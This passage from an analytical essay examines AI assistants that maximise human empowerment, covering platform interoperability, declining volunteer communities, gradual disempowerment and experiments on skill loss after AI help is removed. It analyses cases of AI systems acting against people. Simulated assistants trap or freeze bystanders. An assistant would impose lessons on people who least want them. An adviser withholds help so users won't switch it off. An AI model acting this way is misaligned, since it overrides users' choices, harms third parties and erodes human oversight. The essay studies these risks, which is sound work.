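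Suppose the person in the letter example uses an assistant and an equally good rival through the same messaging app, and the app's owner removes the rival. Total power stays at 3 bits, but unaided power falls from 3 bits to 1 if the person has no other way to reach the rival. In practice most people could still open the rival's own app, so they would lose some convenience and perhaps their earlier conversations, but not the whole 2 bits.

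Interoperability rules are meant to prevent such losses by requiring different companies' products to work together. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to give competitors free access to the same operating system features that their own services use. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google should apply this to AI services that compete with Gemini on Android phones. A rival that can read the screen or send a message when asked, as Gemini can, is a much better substitute than one that works only in its own window. These rules don't help if the rival has already gone out of business.

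Platforms restrict rivals because the companies that run them want customers, advertising revenue and control over their own services, whatever objective their assistants have. None of these cases involves an assistant that maximises human empowerment, so we can't conclude from them that such an assistant would behave the same way. They do show that people can lose alternatives while the service they still use works as well as before.

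### Volunteers who stop helping

Hobbyists who decompile a video game rebuild readable source code from the finished product, which lets others study the game, modify it or move it to another machine. The website decomp.dev listed these projects and tracked their progress. On 15 October 2026 its administrator, who goes by Encounter, announced that the site was shutting down because AI had broken the community side of the work (Koebler, 2026, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, 404 Media).

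A moderately sized game used to take several active volunteers years. Encounter accepts that recent models can speed this up considerably with good guidance and careful review, but objects mainly to people who copy an unfinished project, have AI complete it, and contribute little or nothing to the original. The site's progress counts had been a way to motivate volunteers "when every fraction of a percent took real human effort". With AI, some people were using computing power just to raise the number.

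In the statement, which VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) also covers, Encounter doesn't regard AI itself as the main problem. The site is only partly closed. Kicevski's *decomp.dev Disables Its Public Index as AI-Assisted Ports Strain the Community* (2026) reports that it has disabled its public index and stopped accepting new projects, but will continue to track existing ones on their individual pages. McClure's *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* (2026) notes that some other decompilation communities have given up altogether.

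The case partly resembles the loss of the neighbour. Anybody with an AI subscription can now make a basic version of a game for another machine, so many people can do more than before, but they have fewer volunteers to turn to. Encounter says that these quick versions don't let people add new features and that their makers often don't understand the code, so the substitute is incomplete. The volunteers had published their work for others to build on, and the way some AI users took it made cooperation less rewarding, so they didn't leave just because people stopped needing them.

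Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, provides better evidence of a general decline. In *Large Language Models Reduce Public Knowledge Sharing on Online Q&A Platforms*, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) estimated that activity fell by 25% in the six months after ChatGPT's release. They compared the site with Russian and Chinese equivalents, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. Activity fell among both new and experienced users. When people ask a chatbot their questions in private, they leave no public answers for others to find.

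### When one person's choice removes another's helper

Suppose the neighbour writes letters for ten people, each of whom knows two languages. The neighbour will keep doing so as long as at least five people still ask. Everyone starts with 2 bits of empowerment. Six people then get assistants, one after another. Each rises to 3 bits and stops asking the neighbour. When the sixth stops asking, only four are left, and the neighbour stops writing letters. Those four have no assistant, so they fall from 2 bits to 1.

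The sixth person's choice caused the final loss, but only because five others had already left. None of the six had a reason to stay, since each gained a bit by leaving and lost no total power. An assistant would account for the loss to the other four only if its objective counted everyone's power, it knew about those four, and it could predict when the neighbour would stop.

In simulations, an assistant whose objective covers only one person can reduce other people's power in this way. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, placed a simulated user, a bystander and an assistant in small grids with walls and movable boxes. They trained the assistant to maximise the user's effective empowerment, then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random.

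With the empowerment assistant, the bystander lost empowerment in 43% of the layouts when the assistant could only push boxes next to it, 56% when it could also pull them, 31% when it could move any box from a distance, and 27% when it could also freeze the bystander. An assistant that inferred the user's goal caused this more often in every condition, and in 96% of the layouts when it could freeze the bystander, although the differences in the push-only and push-and-pull conditions could easily be due to chance. Yang and colleagues suggest that the empowerment assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander because its calculations already allowed for the bystander moving at random.

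In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner, and the assistant left it there because moving it would not have helped the user. The neighbour's service lapses for the same reason. In another layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal.

The researchers also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. Of 106 layouts in which the original objective had harmed the bystander, the new one raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. These experiments show harm to third parties but not the loss of a shared service, because nobody relied on the bystanders for help.

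Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight, and create and pass on ideas. If AI does more of this work, institutions will depend less on human cooperation, and people will have less influence over them. A state that raises most of its revenue from automated companies, for example, depends less on its citizens, so by Emerson's rule they have less power over it.

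No one has to intend this result. A firm that keeps its human staff may lose to one that doesn't, and a person who refuses to use AI may fall behind those who accept it. Each decision to use AI can be sensible even if together they remove the workers, experts and institutions that others relied on. Kulveit and colleagues also expect the changes to reinforce one another. For example, companies that need fewer workers could use their wealth to influence laws that might have protected workers.

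This argument concerns a possible future, and the cases above are too small to confirm it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that delegation alone isn't permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the means to replace the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. The means to replace the system may be the hardest of these to keep, because somebody has to pay for them and use them often enough to keep them working, even though they add very little to anyone's total power while the AI is running well.

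## Teaching a skill or doing the task

When a person wants a letter in a language they don't know, an assistant can write the letter or teach them the language. If they learn it, they can still write in it after the assistant has gone. But an assistant that maximises total power has a reason to teach only if the lesson adds to what the person can do while the assistant is there.

### What a lesson costs and what it returns

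Suppose the assistant can teach the person two more languages in one period, say a year. The lessons take some of its time, so during that year the person can get letters written in only four languages and has 2 bits of total power instead of 3. Afterwards they can write in four languages without help.

| | Total power in the first period | Total power in each later period | Unaided power in each later period |
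|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant writes letters throughout | 3 bits | 3 bits | 1 bit |
| The assistant teaches first | 2 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |

The assistant could already write in both new languages, so total power later is 3 bits whether or not the person has learned them. The lesson loses 1 bit and brings no later benefit, so even a more patient assistant wouldn't teach.

Teaching can pay if it also raises total power. With a discount factor of 0.9, a bit in the next period counts as 0.9 bits now, a bit in the period after that counts as 0.81, and so on. These weights add up to 9, so a lesson that costs 1 bit pays only if it adds more than 1/9 bit of total power in each later period. For any discount factor d:

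required gain per period = cost of the lesson × (1 − d)/d

At d = 0.99 the required gain is only 1/99 bit, and at d = 0.5 it is a full bit.

Heitzig and Potham's objective, with the setting used earlier for the pause button, raises the required gain from 0.11 bits to about 0.17. Because the objective protects people with little power, and a lesson temporarily lowers their power, the assistant is less inclined to teach them.

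These figures assume that the person keeps the new skill. If the benefit of a lesson shrank by a fifth each period, the required gain in the letter example would rise from 0.11 bits to 0.31 bits. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a person whose skill grows with practice and decays when they delegate, and who delegates more when AI-assisted work appears to go better than their own. Small differences in initial skill or reliance can lead to very different long-run results, and a more capable AI can increase the risk of skill loss because delegation looks worthwhile for longer. There is also empirical evidence for the concern about lost skill. Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that people did worse without AI after it had helped them.

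### Where a gain can come from

A lesson most clearly raises total power when it teaches something the assistant can't do. A ninth language adds 0.17 bits in each later period, which comes to 1.53 bits after discounting, more than the bit that was lost. Lessons in languages the assistant already covers can also raise total power if the designer lists "a letter that I wrote myself" as a separate goal for each language. Two new languages then raise the number of attainable goals from 10 to 12, a gain of 0.26 bits.

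Limits on the assistant's time have a similar effect. Suppose two recipients need letters at once and the assistant can write only one of them. The person has to write the other, so at least one letter must be in a language they know. The person can then choose from 28 pairs of languages if they know two and 48 if they know four, a gain of 0.78 bits. If the assistant could write both letters in time, all 64 pairs would be possible either way, so the lesson would add nothing.

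People can also learn to give better commands. Heitzig and Potham suggest that β, their number for how reliably a person chooses, could depend on the situation. This would reward the assistant for creating situations in which people choose well. With eight languages on the menu, raising β from 2 to 3 increases the chance of picking the right one from 51% to 74%, and power from 1.08 bits to 2.14. The increase in power is more than nine times the required gain, though channel capacity wouldn't change.

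Getting better at judging the assistant's work adds to a person's power if the goals specify how a letter should read. In the earlier example, the person could judge one Turkish letter in ten and got suitable wording 82% of the time. Suppose the same is true of all six languages they don't know. A lesson in checking translations, perhaps by having another program translate them back, might let them judge half the letters. They would then get suitable wording 90% of the time, and their power would rise from 2.59 bits to 2.78. Learning to read Turkish perfectly would improve the letters in only one of the six languages and add 0.08 bits, which is too little to justify the lesson.

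Some gains from teaching exist only because the assistant lacks certain languages or has limited time, and these disappear as it becomes more capable and faster. Teaching the person to give better commands and check the assistant's work can still bring gains, but it doesn't help them write a letter alone. Total power rises while unaided power stays at 1 bit, so mediated power grows. A very capable assistant with this objective would have more reason to teach people how to use it than how to manage without it.

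### Two opposite forecasts

Heitzig and Potham expect their assistant to teach people useful skills, along with providing information and settling conflicts fairly, but they call this an intuition and don't prove it. The calculation supports the expectation about teaching when a skill extends what the person and the assistant can do together, but not when the assistant can already do the same thing on command. They may have the first case in mind, since they mention teaching as a way to improve people's decisions. To prevent dependence, they propose a separate mechanism instead of relying on teaching. It makes the assistant plan for its own failure, which gives it more reason to teach because it expects to be absent some of the time.

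Jacob Cannell, whose essay made the boldest case for the empowerment objective, expects roughly the opposite. A commenter worried that an AI might brainwash someone into wanting more power so that they would acquire more resources. Cannell replied that an AI more capable than humans would do better to create wealth for the person directly than to change them so that they could create it more effectively.

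This reply also counts against teaching, because training the person wastes time if the AI can produce the same wealth faster. But the argument applies only when the person and the AI would produce the same result, so it doesn't cover skills that make the AI's work more useful, such as knowing what to ask for. Cannell's forecast is the more plausible one for skills that the AI duplicates, which are also the skills a person would need if the AI disappeared.

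### Systems that reward later skill

Designers of tutoring software have to decide how much help to give students. Koedinger and Aleven named this problem the assistance dilemma in their 2007 research on computer tutors. It underlies a long dispute between educators who favour direct instruction and those who want students to discover things for themselves. *Assistance dilemma*, from the learning research centre LearnLab, argues that the best level of help depends on the goal of the lesson and what the student already knows, so neither side is right in general.

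A tutor's problem is simpler than an assistant's in one respect, because an exercise is usually useful only as practice, while the person in the letter example also needs the letter.

In *Assistive Teaching of Motor Control Tasks to Humans*, Srivastava, Bıyık and colleagues (2022) built a tutoring system that aims to make a student's movements as close as possible to an expert's. The software divides recordings of expert performance into short segments and groups similar ones into skills. It then looks for skills the expert used but the student didn't, and builds drills that combine each missing skill with the movements that usually accompany it.

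The researchers tested this on people learning to park a simulated car with a joystick and to write Balinese characters with a mouse or trackpad. Practising separate skills produced about 40% better results than practising whole performances. Tailoring the drills to the student added as much as 25% more, but this further gain fell just short of statistical significance. The system didn't also have to do the task while people learned, so the study doesn't measure how much teaching reduces immediate performance.

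Bragg and Brunskill had earlier tried to improve both immediate performance and learning. Their program took over when the learner's action was much worse than an expert's and left smaller mistakes alone, but they tested it only on simulated learners. *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* (2025) describes a driving coach for human students. The coach compares how a student drives with and without help, and uses the difference to choose the skill the student is most likely to improve next.

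Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, put learning and performance into one objective. Their system shares control of a vehicle with a student, samples several possible courses, and scores each one:

score = w₁ × average learnability + w₂ × task reward

Both weights were 0.5. The learnability of a situation is the reward the student could expect with help minus the reward they could expect alone. The system steers the student towards situations where this difference is large. The general form of the system also reduces its share of control in these situations, so that the student can tell which results come from their own actions.

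Learnability resembles mediated power, because both measure what help adds at that moment. An assistant that maximises total power has no reason to close the gap between what a person can do with and without help, whereas the driving system treats that gap as an opportunity for the student to learn. However, the gap is a good guide to learnability only if help also fails in situations that are much too hard for the student. An assistant that writes perfectly in eight languages would make the six that a person doesn't know look equally learnable, even if the person could learn one in a year and another only in ten.

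The researchers tested the system with 60 people, 30 in a racing simulator and 30 in a parking simulator. In each simulator, a third practised with the new system, a third with ordinary shared control, and a third alone. Everybody drove without help before and after practice.

In the racing test, unaided lap times improved about five times as much with the new system as with ordinary shared control. People who practised alone improved even more, but had about twice as many collisions while practising. Their driving also became less smooth and less like an expert's than that of the group using the new system. In the parking test, the new system's clearest advantage was from a starting angle students hadn't practised, where it produced more than seven times the gain of ordinary shared control. But ordinary shared control led to the fewest collisions during practice.

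The system therefore struck a useful compromise between safety and learning, but the two still conflicted. Each group had only about ten people, and the sessions lasted about an hour, so the results don't show whether people kept the skills.

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, made the same kind of trade in a decision aid. Participants chose the better of two exercise plans for a fictional person. The aid could give no help, show an explanation without a recommendation, show both, or provide both on request. Its reward was

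r = (1 − λ)p + λd

where p is 1 if the current answer is correct and d is 1 if the person later answers a related question correctly without AI. At λ = 0 only present accuracy counts, and at λ = 1 only learning does. The researchers collected answers from 142 people and used them to work out which kind of help was best in each situation. They did this separately for people who like effortful thinking and people who don't.

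Training for accuracy worked well. In the first experiment, with 316 people, those who like effortful thinking reached 75% accuracy with the accuracy-trained aid, compared with 59% alone and 71% for the AI's recommendations. But the researchers had labeled the wrong recommendations for the aid in advance so it could withhold them, and a real system would have to estimate which ones were wrong.

Training for learning was less successful. In the first experiment, people who don't like effortful thinking learned more with the learning-trained aid than with the accuracy-trained one, but not more than with an aid that always showed a recommendation and an explanation. People who like effortful thinking showed no significant difference. In the second experiment, with 964 people, neither group learned significantly more with the learning-trained aid than with the accuracy-trained one. Buçinca and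 colleagues suggest that the signal from later test answers was weak and that none of the four kinds of help reliably improves learning.

In the letter example, p in the reward formula is total power and d is unaided power. Teaching the two languages lowers total power by 1 bit for one period and raises unaided power by 1 bit in every later period, for a discounted total of 9 bits. Teaching gives a higher reward if 9λ is greater than 1 − λ, which is true for any λ above 0.1, so a small weight on unaided power reverses the original result. The assistant would also need an effective way to teach, and the experiments with the decision aid suggest that this may be harder to supply than the reward.

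### Lessons the person didn't ask for

Someone who asks for a letter and gets a grammar lesson has lost some control, even if the lesson is good, because the assistant overrode their preference. The calculation includes part of this loss as the missing bit in the first period, but it doesn't record who decided that the lesson was worth the loss.

The assistant could offer the lesson and let the person choose. If they can have any of the eight letters or the lesson, they have nine options, or 3.17 bits, in the first period, compared with 2 bits if the assistant imposes the lesson. Total power therefore gives the assistant some reason to ask first.

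This reason can fail when the person is likely to refuse. Suppose the lesson teaches a ninth language, so its later benefits are worth 1.53 bits. Imposing it yields 1.53 − 1 = 0.53 bits. Offering it yields 0.17 bits immediately, plus 1.53 bits times the chance that the person accepts. If that chance is below about 24%, imposing the lesson scores higher. The assistant would therefore offer the lesson to people who are fairly likely to accept it and impose it on those who least want it. Rewarding unaided power as well would strengthen this incentive, because even lessons in languages the assistant already knows would then have later benefits.

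One argument for overriding people is that they misjudge what helps them learn, and the joystick parking study gives it some support. Students with tailored drills improved slightly more on average than students who practised separate skills, and were about twice as likely to try reversing into the space, as the expert did. Yet they rated their practice as less helpful. But these students had already agreed to learn to park. A teacher may know better which drill to use, as these results suggest, without having the authority to decide whether somebody should learn at all.

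Advance agreement answers much of the objection. A person could tell the assistant to hold back answers during a weekly hour of Turkish practice, and it would still be following their instructions if it refused to translate something in that hour. Pettit's account allows for earlier instructions like this. The person should also be able to cancel the arrangement, because otherwise an old preference could override every later one.

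Other people's safety can justify compulsory practice. Drivers and pilots may have to take over when automation fails, and their passengers are at risk if they can't. An employer or regulator can require a pilot to practise flying by hand, and the pilot can challenge that rule or take another job. The pilot would have no such opportunity if an assistant quietly reduced its help because it had calculated that learning was better.

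Users may also think an AI is teaching them when it is withholding help for another reason. Steyvers (2025), in *When not to help*, describes an AI adviser that estimates how well someone would do alone and sometimes stays silent, because people might ignore it or switch it off if it intervened too often. Someone using this adviser and someone using a tutor could both be left to work without help, and only a later test without the AI would show whether either had learned anything.

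## What happens to people's skills when assistance is removed

Researchers have begun to run tests in which they let people work with an AI, take it away, and compare how those people then do with others who never had it. Most participants so far have been students or people recruited online, though a few studies cover programmers, lawyers and doctors.

People can do poorly without the AI for different reasons. Suppose the person who writes in two languages uses the assistant for a year and then loses it. They may have forgotten one of the languages, which is deskilling, the loss of a skill they once had. They may still know both but not have learned a third that they would have picked up by writing their own letters. Or they may know as much as they would have without the assistant, but give up on one letter in ten because writing now feels like too much trouble.

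In each case the assistant has a negative lasting effect, meaning that the person's unaided power is lower than if they had never used the assistant.

| Outcome | In the example | Lasting effect | What a study needs to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing a skill | The person forgets one of two languages | −1 bit | An unaided test before the AI use as well as after it |
| Never acquiring a skill | The person doesn't learn a third language | −0.58 bits | A comparison group that worked without AI |
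| Trying less hard | The person gives up on one letter in ten | −0.30 bits | A record of effort, such as skipped questions |

A comparison group matters for lost skills too, since people also forget things without AI. The figure for trying less hard uses goal-attainment power because channel capacity would not change when someone gives up on a letter they could still have written.

### Three experiments that took a chatbot away

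Liu and four co-authors recruited 354 people online to solve 15 fraction problems. About half of them could consult GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given the model each problem and its solution in advance, so typing "answer?" was enough to get a correct reply. They then removed the sidebar without warning, and everyone faced the same last three problems alone. Pay did not depend on the number of correct answers, and participants could skip any problem, so the skip rate is a rough measure of effort.

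People who had used the chatbot solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while the other group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

These figures probably overstate the effect. To exclude people who couldn't do fractions, the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But people with the chatbot could pass by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 26% of the comparison group and only 3% of the chatbot group, so the chatbot group probably kept more people who were weak at fractions.

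The researchers saw the problem and ran a new experiment with 667 people. Everyone first tried three easy problems alone, and the researchers excluded those who solved none, about 12% of one group and 13% of the other. The comparison group also had a sidebar, which showed worked solutions to the easy problems and disappeared at the same moment as the chatbot, so a sudden change on the screen couldn't explain a difference between the groups. The chatbot group solved 71% of the final problems and the comparison group 77%. The gap had shrunk from 17 percentage points to 6 but was still statistically significant. The difference in skipping (10% and 7%) was not statistically significant.

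A third experiment used practice reading questions for the SAT, a US college admissions test. The 168 participants answered five questions with or without GPT-5, then three more alone. On the last three, those who had used GPT-5 got 76% right and skipped 8%, while the others got 89% right and skipped 1%.

In all three experiments, the extra skipping is about half as large as the gap in correct answers, so it would explain only about half of the gap even if people would have solved every problem they skipped. The rest consists of wrong answers, which could come from carelessness or from a lack of practice, since the comparison group had worked through all the earlier problems unaided. People are unlikely to forget how fractions work within 15 minutes, so the results are better evidence of missed practice and lower effort than of deskilling.

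Liu's team suggest two reasons why people might try less hard. Once someone is used to answers that arrive in seconds, working alone may feel slower and more tiring than before. And people who don't struggle with problems may never find out how much they can do. The experiments didn't test either explanation.

In the larger fractions experiment, people with the chatbot reported how they had used it. The 61% who mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while the 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. The remaining 12%, who said they hadn't used it, solved 89%. This last group had much the same experience as the comparison group, yet outscored it by 12 percentage points. Its members were probably better at fractions or more motivated in ways that three easy problems didn't reveal. The gap between those who asked for answers and those who asked for hints may partly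 have the same cause.

### Making help cheaper

Researchers can get around this difficulty by randomly making help more attractive to some people than to others. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) did this with 124 people solving logic puzzles, in which they used five clues to put six objects in order. Participants worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without access to help, then alone again. The "AI" was a simple program that was always right, and each request for help revealed the correct place of one object.

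Participants earned one point for each puzzle they solved. During the middle stage, one group could not get help, a second lost 0.18 points for each request, and a third lost 0.1.

| Group | People | Average number of requests | Gain in correct objects per minute, first stage to last | Time per puzzle in the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 42 | – | 1.95 | 92 seconds |
| Expensive help | 39 | 3.33 | 1.66 | 87 seconds |
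| Cheap help | 43 | 6.67 | 1.32 | 112 seconds |

The gains are in the order we would expect if cheaper help slowed learning, but the evidence is weak. People asked for help more often when it was cheap, and they gained less than people with no help, but both differences pass only a lenient statistical test, which gives a false positive one time in ten when there is no real difference. Accuracy in the last stage was almost identical across the groups. The clearest difference was in speed. People who had previously had cheap help took 20 to 25 seconds longer on each puzzle. Every group improved, so on average people with cheap help didn't lose a skill, but they seem to have learned a little less.

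In the last stage of the study, people who had asked for help placed 3.42 correct objects per minute, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't. This difference doesn't show that getting help lowered later performance, because people weren't randomly assigned to the two groups. Those who hadn't asked include 33 people who could have had help but didn't want it, and they may have found the puzzles easier.

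Wu and colleagues therefore built a statistical model that adjusts for each person's initial ability. Improvement was related to the share of time people spent thinking before they first asked for help, but not to the number of requests they made. One more minute of independent work, out of the 20, was associated with about 1.5% better accuracy and 2.5% faster answers later. This link may not be causal, because people who enjoy puzzles may both think longer and learn more.

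Performance with help was a misleading guide to later ability. When the researchers predicted people's final speed from their speed in the middle stage, they overestimated it for those who had used help and underestimated it for those who hadn't.

### A chatbot that answers and a chatbot that gives hints

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of AI help with no AI help in an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students in Turkey. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* describes the three groups. One practised with GPT Base, which worked much like ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which drew on input from teachers and gave students hints instead of answers. The third had only traditional resources, such as textbooks.

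*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that practice scores were 48% higher with GPT Base than without AI, and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. When students later worked alone, those who had used GPT Base did 17% worse than those who had practiced without AI. Students who had used GPT Tutor largely avoided this loss.

The sessions covered part of the students' normal curriculum, so the students were still learning the material, and the 17% is best understood as learning that didn't take place. GPT Tutor's users did more than twice as well as other students while they had it, but ended up close to them without it. GPT Tutor gave them a lot of mediated power but had little lasting effect on their skills.

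Part of the harm from GPT Base may have come from its mistakes. Most students simply asked it for the answer, and it was right only 51% of the time, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Current models make far fewer errors in school mathematics. But the chatbot in Liu's experiments had the correct solutions, and its users still did worse afterwards, so wrong answers can't fully explain the harm.

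### Programmers learning a new library

Someone new to a tool has no skill with it to lose. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that helps a program do several things at once. None had used Trio before. Half could ask a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

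The chatbot group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15% of the available marks, although the paper gives 17%. The group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent as long as 11 minutes composing questions. But all 26 people with the chatbot finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

The two groups differed most on questions about finding errors in code. People without the chatbot had run into more errors and fixed them on their own, and Shen and Tamkin think they learned by doing so. The quiz covered errors, concepts and reading code, but not writing it, so it is a better measure of whether people could check an assistant's work than of whether they could program without one.

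Participants had mixed reasons to learn. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, says in its account of the study that participants knew a quiz would follow. But they were told to finish the tasks as fast as they could, and their pay didn't depend on the quiz.

The researchers watched recordings of the sessions and sorted most of the chatbot users by how they had worked.

| What people did with the chatbot | People | Average quiz score | Average time on the tasks |
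|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it find or check errors again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about that code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

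These groups are tiny and people chose their own way of working, so the exact scores mean little. Still, the two people who asked questions about the code they had received did far better on the quiz than those who only pasted it in, and took less than five minutes longer. If a larger trial found the same, people could ask for finished work and still learn from it.

### Trials in which AI users learned more

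The most detailed evidence on the other side comes from *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). Contractor and Reyes gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the US up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half the students, chosen at random, could use AI, and most of those who used it chose ChatGPT. Everyone took one test straight afterwards and another about a week later, both without AI.

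On the immediate test, students who had been free to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points above the comparison group's 56.3%. A week later, they scored 3.9 points above the comparison group's 50%. They also wrote a new essay without AI that week, and graders who didn't know which group each student was in rated their essays somewhat higher than the comparison group's. Both of these later results narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. The immediate gain may be slightly overstated, because students with AI were more likely to break the rules of that test. The researchers estimate that rule-breaking accounts for about a fifth of the gain, and they found no rule-breaking a week later.

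AI helped these students but held back the programmers learning Trio, partly because the two experiments rewarded different things. The students earned lottery tickets for correct test answers as well as for good essays, whereas the programmers had to finish quickly. How the students used their time also mattered. Both groups spent nearly all of their 35 minutes on the assignment, but those with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. Outside a laboratory, they could have finished early and done something else, so Contractor and Reyes don't conclude that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall.

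A study of Chinese secondary students by Strömberg and colleagues, which Contractor and Reyes cite, supports this explanation. The loss in exam scores among AI users was concentrated in those who finished their homework fastest. Users who spent as long on homework as other students did just as well in exams.

Contractor and Reyes also combined 14 earlier randomised trials that tested people without AI after they had learned with it. On average, people who had used AI scored 0.19 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29), enough to move an average student past about 58% of the comparison group. However, many trials in this field test software designed for teaching, so the average is weak evidence of what happens when somebody uses an ordinary chatbot to get a job done.

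Several of the individual trials show how varied the results are:

- In Sierra Leone, 48 mathematics classes either used a guided-learning feature of Google's Gemini in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks or continued as usual. The classes with Gemini did 0.26 standard deviations better on a test without AI.
- Dental students in Cyprus completed an assignment on radiation biology with ChatGPT or with a conventional search of the literature. The ChatGPT group did 0.52 standard deviations better on an unannounced exam, which 70 of the 77 students sat.
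- In a trial with 69 beginners aged 10 to 17, an AI that wrote code greatly improved their work during training. On an unaided test straight afterwards they scored 61%, compared with 63% for beginners who had trained without it. A week later they were slightly ahead at modifying code, but the difference was marginal.

In other studies, people lose the benefit when the AI is removed, but their skills are no worse than before. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that in a 2024 experiment by Karny and colleagues, AI improved people's performance while they had it, with no detectable loss or gain in skill afterwards. Shen and Tamkin cite a similar finding for business consultants, who could do more technical work with AI but not after it was removed. One of the papers they cite compares the AI to an exoskeleton. In these studies, AI increased people's total power while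 they had it and left their unaided power about the same.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* also describes a less reassuring four-week experiment. People again did better while using AI. But their accuracy before receiving assistance in each session didn't measurably improve from week to week, and their accuracy on new questions just after using the AI declined, a pattern that a single session can't reveal.

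### Doctors and other experienced workers

Studies of students and beginners can show whether AI interferes with learning. Researchers have done much less work with people who already have a skill, which is needed to find out whether they lose it.

The best-known study concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for growths. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, so hospitals track the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen. Doctors there still did some examinations without the software, and the researchers compared these with examinations from before it was introduced.

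The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) in the three months before the software arrived. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without it (22.4%). The fall of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance alone, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for other measured factors.

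This was an observational study, and the before-and-after comparison leaves room for other explanations. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, collect the published objections:

- The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find.
- Only 19 doctors took part, so a change in the work of a few of them could have moved the average.
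- The number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths didn't fall significantly. This is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill, although a study of this size could miss a modest fall in rarer findings.
- The study didn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they look for growths.

Without the withdrawal times, it is harder to tell whether the doctors lost skill or tried less hard. If they were withdrawing the instrument faster, they may have been as good as ever at recognising an adenoma but less thorough in looking for one. A hospital could fix that by setting a minimum time. If they took as long as before and still missed more, a loss of skill would be more likely. The fall in detection is a good reason for hospitals to keep measuring unaided performance, but it is too uncertain to establish that these doctors had lost a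 skill.

A study of newer doctors suggests the opposite. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the records of six doctors and found that those who had trained with detection software had better quality measures in their later independent work. With only six doctors, however, differences in talent could easily produce such a result.

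Evidence from offices is similarly mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite a trial in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not that of junior ones. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to see what was good about a draft and reuse it. Contractor and Reyes also cite research on customer-support agents, and its results are consistent with the agents having learned from the AI.

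Older technologies have had mixed effects on people's skills. Margondai and colleagues summarise research on pilots, which found that automation left their manual flying skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that students' skills improved with calculators. Margondai and colleagues suggest that generative AI could have a different effect, because a chatbot can write the argument that a calculator leaves people to work out themselves. They regard this as a hypothesis with only limited early support.

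### What kind of help, and for how long

Whether the AI replaces a person's own thinking is the most consistent predictor of how they do later. Much of the evidence comes from comparing people who chose to use AI differently, but some experiments have randomly chosen which people to steer toward a particular way of using it. Contractor and Reyes found six that did this with the same AI tool, including the one by Bastani and colleagues. In four of them, encouraging people to use the tool for learning improved later scores by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations. Of the other two, one compared a specially designed tutor with ordinary ChatGPT and found no clear difference in knowledge. The other gave students written advice, which stopped some of them from pasting in questions but didn't raise their exam scores.

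Regular practice at recalling the material seems to help too. In *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026), an AI quizzed all the students before a lesson. Over the next seven weeks, some did spaced practice in recalling what they had learned, while others used AI to study however they liked. Those who did the spaced practice performed better at the end. The study compared ways of using AI, so it can't show how either group would have done without AI.

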